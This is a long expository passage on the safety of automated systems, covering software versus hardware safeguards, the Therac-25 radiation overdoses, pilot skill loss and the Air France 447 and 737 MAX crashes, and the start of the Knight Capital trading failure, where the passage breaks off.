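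### Whether software deserves the same rank

The case for engineering controls was built largely on physical devices such as guards and ventilation, and software fails differently. A switch in a bumper wears out, and the company can test a thousand switches and count the failures to get a usable failure rate, such as one in a hundred. The software rule that slows robots near people doesn't wear out. It fails only in situations its programmers got wrong, such as when a person is kneeling, but it fails every time in those.

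The Department of Defense's standard describes estimating the probability that a single software function will fail as "difficult at best", and rules out basing the estimate on historical data. A software safeguard's failure probability therefore can't simply be multiplied with those of other safeguards. Adding copies doesn't help either, because forty robots running the same code all make the same mistake. Software is also easy to weaken. A programmer under pressure to speed up deliveries can change three metres to one by editing a number, whereas removing forty bumpers takes tools and somebody would notice. The Therac-25 radiation machine relied on software for protection that hardware interlocks had provided on earlier models.

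A defender of software can reply that it keeps the main advantage of a device, since nobody has to remember to use it. Engineers can also check it in other ways. The military standard bases the amount of checking on how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has. If an accident could kill someone and nothing can intervene once the software acts, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If a separate controller has to complete each command and there are independent backups for each hazard, the minimum no longer includes analysing the code. A human approver could presumably be that controller, so approval gates and independent safeguards can both help reduce the checking required.

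Physical devices can have design errors too. A bumper at knee height on a standing adult might pass over the hand of someone lying on the floor. A safeguard's rank should depend most on whether it shares anything with the system whose failures it is meant to catch. A simple speed limit that runs on its own computer, with its own sensor, may deserve nearly the same rank as a bumper, but the warehouse's slow-down rule doesn't, because it relies on the robots' own camera software.

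The medical scheme is a reasonable compromise. IHI puts software changes in the intermediate group, although its example is an alert, which still depends on a doctor paying attention.

### Taking the automation away

If the automated system is the hazard, switching it off counts as elimination, the top level of the hierarchy, so withdrawal would be the best remedy. None of the three lists rules this out, but there are reasons to think that people who use them seldom consider it.

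Timing is one obstacle to eliminating a hazard. NIOSH notes that elimination is easiest and cheapest while a process is still being designed, and can be the hardest change to make to an existing one. Accidents mostly happen after the company has bought the robots and laid off the workers who pushed the trolleys. Machine designers, the main audience for ISO 12100, are also unlikely to conclude that nobody should have the machine. The military standard asks for elimination "if possible", so a project's managers can easily decide that it isn't possible.

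Elimination can also get lost when people adapt the list. The medical scheme has no category called elimination, although one of its examples of a forcing function is to stop using universal adaptors. In the English mental health trust, only three of the 193 proposals counted as elimination or substitution. One was to stop staff using their personal mobile phones and provide lockers for them, so withdrawing a technology is at least possible. These proposals come from hospitals, where the hazard is seldom an automated system, so they are weak evidence of what a warehouse or a bank would do.

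Withdrawing the automation is not necessarily the safest choice either, because elimination removes a particular hazard and the work still has to get done. If people go back to pushing heavy trolleys, no robot will hit them, but more of them may hurt their backs. NIOSH asks employers who are considering a substitute to compare its new risks with the original ones, and the same comparison makes sense when manual work replaces a robot.

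The warehouse could also eliminate collisions by removing people from the aisles and having robots do all the work there. A summary of ISO (2010), the current machine standard, includes automation among the ways to limit people's exposure to hazards. The top of the hierarchy therefore supports withdrawing the robots and automating the whole floor equally well, and a company that has already paid for forty robots will probably prefer the second option.

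## Therac-25 and the return of hardware interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, left some of the usual safety hardware out of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine because a computer could do the same checks. Hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and AECL then spent years adding hardware to catch errors that the software missed.

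There was no official inquiry like the one after Three Mile Island. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account. Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and could find out little about how AECL had managed the software.

### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that fires a beam of electrons. The electrons can treat tumours near the skin directly. For deeper tumours, the beam strikes a target that converts it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens them out. The filter absorbs so much of the X-rays that this treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times as strong.

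A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. In the electron position, magnets spread the weak beam over a safe area. The X-ray position held the target and the filter. In a third position, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would land, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was that the strong beam would come on with no target or filter in its path.

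AECL and a French company, CGR, had built an earlier model, the Therac-20. They based it on a machine that hospitals had already used without a computer, and the computer only made it more convenient. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe operation. In the Therac-25, software took over many of these checks. It calculated the turntable's position from three small switches and controlled whether the beam could turn on.

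One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, reusing code from older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no reason for the figure.

### Six overdoses

The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can be fatal. The doses below are estimates, and clinics that later simulated the faults got widely varying results.

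| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts, minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
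| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died of complications in April |

The operators had some power to stop these treatments, but almost no information to guide them. After a serious fault, the machine suspended treatment and needed a complete reset. After a fault classified as minor in the software, it paused, and the operator could continue by pressing P, up to five times. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The messages were often just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual didn't explain. One operator testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

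At Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and the display showed no dose. The operator pressed P after each pause, as was standard practice, and the same thing happened until the fifth pause, when the machine suspended treatment.

### The fast edit at Tyler

The Tyler operator was quick at the keyboard. In March 1986 she typed "x" for X-ray when she needed "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients had X-rays. The fault then developed as follows:

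1. When she reached the bottom of the screen, the software treated the prescription as complete. It looked up the beam settings for X-rays and started to adjust a set of magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
2. She saw the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to an "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the 8 seconds were over.
3. The software was meant to look for edits during that time, but because of a programming error it stopped looking after the first magnet. It kept the X-ray settings.
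4. A separate routine, which controlled the turntable, did pick up the edit and put the turntable in the electron position.
5. The screen showed an electron treatment, ready to go. She turned the beam on, and the patient received a beam of X-ray strength with no target in front of it.

The beam overwhelmed the ion chambers, the sensors that measure the dose, so the display showed 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had entered. She pressed P to continue the treatment. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up from the table when the second burst hit him. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door.

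The Therac-20 had the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his machine whenever a new class of students started using it. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' odd ways of editing prescriptions triggered the same fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt. The two machines differed in other ways, but few accidents allow such a direct comparison of the same error with and without a hardware safeguard.

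### The counter at Yakima

The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, either at the console or on a hand control in the room, to move it back for treatment.

While the machine was getting ready, a routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. If the variable was not zero, the software checked whether the turntable was in the right place. But the variable was a single byte, which can only hold 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check.

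The operator gave the "set" command at such a moment. The full-strength beam came on with the turntable still in the mirror position and scattered off the mirror into the patient. AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding one to it. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident eighteen months earlier.

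### Fixing the wrong part

AECL made its first fix after the Hamilton accident. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, but suspected one of the switches that indicated the turntable's position. They changed the design so that a single faulty switch could no longer give a misleading signal, and added a software check that the turntable was moving. AECL told hospitals that the new arrangement was safer by a factor of at least 100,000. It also told the FDA that it could not be certain of the accident's cause.

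That figure also misled hospital staff in Yakima. When a patient there developed a striped burn in December 1985, they looked for causes other than the machine, and even X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not believed the machine could be at fault after such an improvement. AECL replied in February 1986 that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage.

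Others had already proposed something close to the eventual remedy. In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, a sensor that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January, but AECL did not install it. The regulator also wanted dose-rate faults to suspend treatment, so that operators could not press P to continue, but AECL instead reduced the number of times they could press it from five to three.

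The potentiometer probably wouldn't have saved the Tyler patients, because the turntable there was in the prescribed position and the beam was wrong. It might well have prevented the second Yakima accident.

After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing wrong and suggested an electrical problem. An engineering firm ruled that out, and the clinic resumed using the machine on 7 April 1986. The second Tyler patient was burned four days later. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually found that the fault appeared only if someone edited the prescription quickly, and Hager had to practise before he could reproduce the fault reliably. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he couldn't reproduce it, and Hager told him he needed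 to type faster.

### From a taped-over key to a hardware interlock

On 15 April, AECL wrote to every clinic with a temporary remedy. Staff were to pull the cap off the key that moved the cursor up and fix its contacts open with electrical tape. Anyone who made a typing mistake would have to enter the whole prescription again. This made the machine less convenient to operate but no better able to detect an overdose. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and on 2 May it declared the Therac-25 defective and demanded a corrective action plan.

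AECL's first plan, in June 1986, had six items. The most important was a circuit board that would shut off the beam after one abnormally strong pulse, without relying on the software. Until then, the machine had shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. The plan also called for fixing the Tyler bug, making all 64 numbered malfunctions suspend treatment, and limiting the editing keys.

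The FDA spent the rest of the year asking for evidence that the software changes would work. AECL replied in September that it had no single test plan for the software. It submitted revised plans in November and December, and was still answering questions when the sixth accident happened on 17 January 1987. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents, which no clinic had yet received, would have prevented this one.

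That accident changed what the regulators would accept. An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not find every way the software might fail, and that he was not convinced all the dangerous faults had been found. On 10 February, the FDA told AECL that the plan was insufficient without a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL had announced such an interlock a week earlier, along with the potentiometer. The FDA and Canada's regulator also asked AECL to advise clinics to stop routine treatment, though clinics could still treat a patient whose need outweighed the risk. The withdrawal from routine use lasted until August 1987.

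Some clinics that owned the machines had already added their own hardware, including an interlock in Vancouver that AECL called redundant. In March 1987, the clinics met AECL and the regulators and agreed on a list of changes in one day. Leveson and Turner conclude that users drove the process and that AECL was slow to respond.

AECL issued the fifth and final plan in July 1987. It included the single-pulse shutdown in both hardware and software, the potentiometer, and an interlock that kept the beam off if the turntable was in the mirror position or between positions. The shutdown circuit reacted to a beam that was too strong, while the interlock addressed the mirror position, where the machine had no ion chamber to measure the beam.

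Checking the software remained difficult to the end. An FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test results seemed to show that the Tyler repair didn't work. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

The clearest reason for preferring hardware comes from a further review, which AECL finished in late 1988. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, an outside consultant inspected the code that controlled the beam's spreading and energy, and found no path that would make it behave wrongly. But the code was complicated and time was short, so the inspection couldn't provide much confidence. AECL therefore decided to add interlocks independent of the computer for both functions. They were among ten hardware changes due by mid-1989, more than three years after the Tyler accidents.

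### What operators could no longer override

Under the final plan, any interruption related to measuring the dose would suspend treatment, and operators would have to re-enter every setting before restarting. They could no longer resume by pressing the P key. AECL had wanted to keep the one-key restart for some dose-rate and beam-tilt faults, but the FDA refused. The restriction seems justified, because the P key had let operators continue without any way of knowing whether it was safe.

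Operators got better information in return. Readable messages replaced the error numbers, and the potentiometer showed them the turntable's position. They also got a foot switch that they had to hold down while certain parts of the machine moved, which gave them control over that movement but not over the beam.

The Therac-25 is therefore mainly a case of adding independent safeguards. The final plan also listed 23 software changes beyond the main ones, and the machine was withdrawn for about six months. Human authority increased only slightly. The computer still positioned the turntable and set the beam, and neither AECL nor the regulators proposed returning those jobs to people. Operator discipline played little part, apart from temporary instructions such as checking the turntable by eye.

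The case supports the idea that serious failures lead to caution, but it took five accidents and pressure from two governments and a well-organised group of customers to get AECL to reach the final plan, and a sixth accident happened before it did.

### Whether the hardware stayed

Leveson and Turner warned engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and noted that companies were already removing them in aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons. In *The Therac-25* (2017), a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson reports that little had changed. She writes that software still often replaces hardware backups, and that where the backups remain, software often controls them. She calls the FDA's original response impressive but its later follow-through weak. She draws on three decades of helping to investigate accidents and reading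 accident reports, which is substantial evidence, but she gives no figures for how many products have lost their interlocks.

In radiotherapy itself, the evidence mostly goes against her. Douglas Moseley, a medical physicist who worked at AECL as a student, argues in *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists with coding skills* (Moseley, Park and Wang, 2026) that in their later accelerators, all manufacturers made beam monitoring independent of functions like the user interface. He is arguing one side of a debate and cites no source for this. "Independent" could also mean a separate computer rather than a circuit.

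Descriptions of particular machines support him, though. *Acceptance procedure for the linear accelerator component of the 1.5 T MRI‐linac* describes tests on a recent accelerator that has a second, independent ion chamber. The machine interrupts treatment if its two dose readings disagree or if the dose per pulse is wrong, which is close to what AECL had to add in 1987. Centres that treat patients with ion beams also keep independent interlock systems as a backup to the main control room, according to *A Modular System for Treating Moving Anatomical Targets With Scanned Ion Beams*. An international standard for medical accelerators helps to explain why interlocks survive. It sets limits beyond which an interlock has to stop the machine, according to In Compliance Magazine's *New Edition of IEC 60601-2-1 Published*. A manufacturer that wanted to save money on interlocks would have to evade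 both the standard and the tests that physicists run on each new machine.

Software still causes many of the problems in these machines. *Error Types and Associations of Clinically Significant Events* (Jairam et al., 2020) analysed 165 American recalls of accelerators and related products from 2010 to 2016. The FDA attributed 42% of them to software design and 26% to device design. The odds that a recall involved a wrong dose or a badly aimed beam were 3.7 times as high for control software as for the accelerators themselves. Recalls don't necessarily involve injuries, and the study doesn't show whether any interlock was missing. Software may still cause these errors because a beam monitor can only compare the beam with the prescription it receives, so it can't detect that other software has sent the wrong patient's plan. This would fit Leveson's view that most software accidents come from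 mistakes in the software's requirements, and that coding errors like the two in the Therac-25 are an unusual cause.

Her warning may apply better to newer kinds of medical device. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* attributes 42% of AI device recalls to software design, compared with 6% of recalls for all devices cleared through the same American process. Much of that gap is unsurprising because AI devices are largely software. An iPhone app that diabetics used to control a Tandem Diabetes Care insulin pump is a more telling case. The app drained the pump's battery, and the pump shut down earlier than users expected. *Translating a VDM Model of a Medical Device into Kapture* (2025) cites 224 reported injuries. This could happen without the pump miscalculating a dose, and any safeguard running on the same battery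 would have shut down too.

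## Airliners, pilot skill and the ironies of automation

A radiation machine like the Therac-25 can stop treating the patient when something goes wrong, but an airliner has to keep flying. When its automation fails, a pilot has to take over, perhaps after hours of doing very little.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this tends to go badly. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. By an irony she meant a situation whose result is the opposite of what people would expect.

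Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to get rid of them. She says designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she had no figures because the people who collect them rarely publish them. The operator is also left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks.

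The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. When a plant's output has to change, an experienced operator brings the process smoothly to its new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades too, and an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A takeover also demands more skill than normal work, because it usually means something unusual has gone wrong. She reports a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations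 would never acquire.

People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as the computer makes them.

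Automation can even hide a fault by compensating for it. Strauch (2017), in an article also called *Ironies of Automation*, describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines on the way to San Francisco in 1985. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course by steering harder and harder against the imbalance. When it reached its limit, it disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots recovered only after the forces of the dive pulled the landing gear out, which slowed the aircraft. Strauch worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and took part in the investigation.

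Bainbridge accepted automation but suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or at least practise in a simulator. Where shutting down is simple and low-cost, she thought the system should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, no operator can respond in time, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she said, nobody should build the plant. Her last irony is that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators get so little practice at work.

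### How one error leads to the next

These ironies can turn into a spiral if each accident leads to a remedy that makes the next takeover harder:

1. A person makes an error, and investigators blame it for an accident.
2. The owner automates the task to prevent that error.
3. People now practise the task less and spend more time monitoring.
4. The automation meets a situation it can't handle. Someone who is out of practice takes over and makes a new kind of error.
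5. Investigators blame that error as well, and the owner automates more.

People can stop the spiral at several points. After the first error, investigators might trace the mistake to a confusing display, which the owner can fix without automating the task. An airline can prevent the third step by scheduling practice. Engineers can make the fourth step less likely with automation that fails early and obviously, or with a backup that doesn't need a person. After the second accident, the owner can give people better information or more power to override the system instead of automating another task.

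Accidents can also become rarer while the spiral continues. Suppose a fleet's automation hands control to the pilots 100 times a year, and pilots in good practice mishandle 1 in 100 of these handovers, causing one accident a year. Better automation cuts the handovers to 5 a year, but the pilots get out of practice and mishandle 1 in 20. There are now 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 accidents a year, or one every four years. Accidents are a quarter as frequent as before, even though each handover is five times as likely to cause one. If the pilots had kept their old skills, there would be an accident only every 20 years.

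The numbers are invented, but flying did become safer as cockpits became more automated. Strauch writes that the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year when Bainbridge's paper came out. As of 2017, its two most recent fatal airline accidents had been in 2013 and 2009. He attributes the improvement partly to more reliable hardware and software, including systems that warn pilots about mountains and other aircraft, and partly to better procedures, oversight and training. This record is good evidence that automation hasn't made flying more dangerous overall, but it doesn't show that the loss of skill is harmless.

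### What happens to attention and skill

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on how people monitor automated systems. People became complacent when they had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. Together with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, this suggests that people will monitor automation poorly both when they have nothing else to do and when they are busy with other tasks. Experts became complacent as well as beginners, and simple practice did not prevent it.

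Parasuraman and Manzey also looked at automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid didn't flag it, or follow the aid when it is wrong. Training and instructions didn't prevent this, and it affected teams as well as individuals. These findings are evidence against relying on operator discipline as a remedy, whether the operators are pilots or test drivers in self-driving cars.

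Skill is a separate problem, and the evidence on it is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. A second pilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

The pilots could still handle the aircraft reasonably well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 10% of the time when flying by hand and 2% on autopilot, but with so few pilots the difference could be due to chance. Partial automation caused a clearer problem in the climb after an abandoned landing, when pilots flying by hand missed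 their target speed 38% of the time with the flight director and automatic throttle on and 6% without them.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. None practised navigating without the flight computer. When they had to navigate without it, only one completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

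Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots about them:

| Fault | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 69% | 75% left their assigned altitude | 81% |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 63% | 38% left their assigned heading | 56% |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning | 94% |

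Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before resolving the airspeed problem, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said their regular training included practice with puzzling instruments did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, except during the faults, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76).

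This small study of volunteers had no comparison group of pilots who fly without automation and no record of the volunteers' performance years earlier, so it can't measure how much skill they had lost. The correlations don't show the cause either, because a less conscientious pilot might both daydream more and navigate worse. But the results fit older research in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their control skills and lost much of their ability to remember procedures and recognise problems. The pattern suggests that hand-flying on a clear day may preserve the skills pilots were least likely to lose.

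### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

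The displays showed false speeds for about a minute at most. Pilots were supposed to keep the nose angle and engine thrust at safe values and follow a procedure for unreliable airspeed. Neither copilot called for the procedure. The copilot flying pulled the nose up sharply, and within a minute the aircraft was outside the limits of safe flight. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but according to the French investigators, the crew never understood that they were stalling.

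In the simulator study, 14 of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose when they first got a stall warning. But they knew they were being tested, and no lives were at risk.

Parts of the French investigators' final report, published in 2012, seem to illustrate the spiral's fourth step. The copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in using the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. But the report also lists many faults in the equipment. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the pilots got no clear message about it. The flight director repeatedly disappeared and came back, and may have encouraged them to keep doing the wrong thing. The stall warning stopped working whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it could go silent during a severe stall. Airlines and regulators also knew that the probes could ice up. Air France had modified its first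 aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had considered requiring the change but decided against it.

Air France finished replacing that model of probe on 11 June, and by February 2010 it had switched to another manufacturer's probes. It also gave its pilots an extra simulator session on unreliable airspeed, starting that summer. The investigators asked EASA to require regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude, and to add surprise to training, because pilots usually knew which exercise was coming. They also wanted clearer warnings. One recommendation would have slightly increased human authority by having EASA consider when the flight director should come back on only after a pilot acted.

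The recommendations were mostly about helping pilots use the authority they already had. None involved flying the cruise by hand, and the autopilot remained in use.

Regulators then took up manual flying more generally. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) told American airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but didn't require them to. EASA (2013) issued a similar recommendation. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reported that the FAA had repeated the message in a new alert that year. The FAA has also advised airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. That advice is reasonable, but it leaves airlines without an enforceable minimum.

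The FAA suggested practising manual flying when the workload is low and outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. That makes sense for passenger safety, but the Air France copilots had to take over at an altitude in that range. Pilots can realistically practise taking over at such altitudes only in simulators, which reproduce some unusual situations poorly.

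Upset-recovery training, which teaches pilots to recover from stalls and other dangerous positions, became compulsory. American airlines had to provide it by March 2019, and Europe added it to the training of new airline pilots that December. Air France 447 wasn't the only reason, since the American rule also followed the 2009 crash of a commuter aircraft near Buffalo, in which the captain responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls.

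Concern about everyday practice in manual flying has lasted, but it is less clear that pilots now practise more. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, summarises a survey with 5,650 respondents. Overall, respondents thought that manual skills remain essential and that pilots can lose them without regular practice. These opinions don't show how often pilots fly by hand.

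### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes began with a designer's error, the other irony Bainbridge described. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) says Boeing meant MCAS to smooth out the differences from earlier models for certification. Boeing also insisted that pilots who already flew the 737 needed no additional training, and it didn't tell them that MCAS existed.

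The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor gave a false high reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots brought it back up each time until they lost control and the aircraft hit the sea. All 189 people on board died.

The same aircraft had had the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit, and the crew landed safely after they thought to cut power to the tail's motor, using a pair of switches that pilots already had.

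After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots about the fault and reminded them of the switches, while Boeing worked on new software. This response relied on operator discipline, and it lasted a little over four months. In March 2019, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back with the hand wheel. They turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

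Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including the reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, the lack of information about MCAS, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. A committee of the US House of Representatives focused its inquiry on Boeing's management and the FAA's weak oversight. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, and the NTSB objected that they had said too little about the crew's performance. Hollnagel and Dekker think the pilots "didn't stand much of a chance". That seems right for the Lion Air crew, who had to diagnose software they had never heard of. The Ethiopian crew knew more, but the procedure they had been given was much harder to carry out at high speed.

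Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, a withdrawal that lasted 20 months in the United States. In November 2020, the FAA set out the conditions for flying it again:

- MCAS must compare both sensors, and it switches off if they disagree significantly.
- It may act only once each time the angle gets too high.
- It may not push so hard that pilots can't counter it by pulling back on the control column.
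- Pilots must train in a simulator before flying the aircraft.

The first two conditions are software safeguards. The third restores human authority, because pilots can now always overpower MCAS with the controls they are already holding, and the fourth concerns pilot skill. MCAS stayed, although the FAA could have demanded an aircraft that didn't need it.

The safeguards still rely on the pilots. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the computer turns MCAS off and the crew flies without it. The conditions should outlast the advice on manual flying, because they are legally binding and an airline can't drop the sensor comparison to save money.

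Neither case therefore fits the spiral's last step well. Pilots got more training after Air France 447, and more training and more control after the MAX crashes. They kept the automation in both cases.

### Whether the ironies still hold

Strauch thinks the ironies of automation persist, and probably will for a long time. No designer can promise a system without surprises, so regulators and the public will want a person available, and that person will have the problems Bainbridge described. He points to three accidents in which pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed and failed to monitor that speed. In 1984 a DC-10 landed 30 knots too fast in New York and ran off the runway. In 2009 a Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam after slowing to 107 knots, though the crew had selected 144, and nine people died. In 2013 a Boeing 777 reached San Francisco about 20 knots too slow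 and hit the edge of the runway, killing three. Such repetition is unusual because airlines and regulators study accident reports closely. The 777's airline had told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible, and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

He adds that airlines have little reason to provide more training than the rules require, because it costs money and brings in no revenue. Meanwhile, designers keep adding functions that pilots have to learn on the job. Three accidents over nearly 30 years can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that publicity alone doesn't fix it.

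Hollnagel and Dekker extend the argument to training, procedures and design. In their view, organisations try to make people behave as predictably as machines, then rely on them to improvise when something happens that nobody planned for. They see people's ability to vary how they work as an asset that makes up for designers' limited foresight. They argue from theory and earlier studies and present no new measurements. Their argument fits the Lion Air crash, where the crew had no adequate procedure to follow. It fits Air France 447 less well, because that crew did have a procedure and would probably have survived by following it.

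### Flying with fewer pilots

Long flights carry at least one extra pilot so that two can stay at the controls while another rests. Manufacturers have proposed having one pilot fly alone during the cruise, which would let airlines drop the extra pilot on some routes. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. A more ambitious version would use only one pilot for the whole flight.

The Air France accident is a good test of the proposal. The aircraft left safe flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, and the captain needed about 90 seconds to return to the cockpit. In a similar emergency, a pilot alone in the cockpit would have to solve the problem before help arrived. The investigators found that the second copilot's corrections, though imprecise, were sufficient for managing the flight path in the short term. A defender of the proposal could fairly reply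 that he didn't save the flight either, and that automation bias affects teams too, but without him nobody would have been there to correct the pilot who was pulling the nose up.

A 2025 study commissioned by EASA did not find enough evidence that, with current cockpits, flying the cruise with one pilot would be as safe as with two. The risks included a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming ill, and having no colleague to catch mistakes. EASA has since prioritized research on more advanced cockpits over writing rules for such flights. Airlines therefore still need two pilots at the controls, though better automation could reopen the question.

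## Knight Capital and automatic trading limits

People who oversee automated share trading can have less time to react than the Air France crew did. On 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, produced about 1,500 trades a second. Staff took 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

Knight traded for itself and for customers, and handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The main record of the failure is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

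### A reused flag and a missed server

A program called SMARS sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. It took in a "parent" order, such as a customer's request to buy 500 shares, and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill it. The fault built up over nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg used a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
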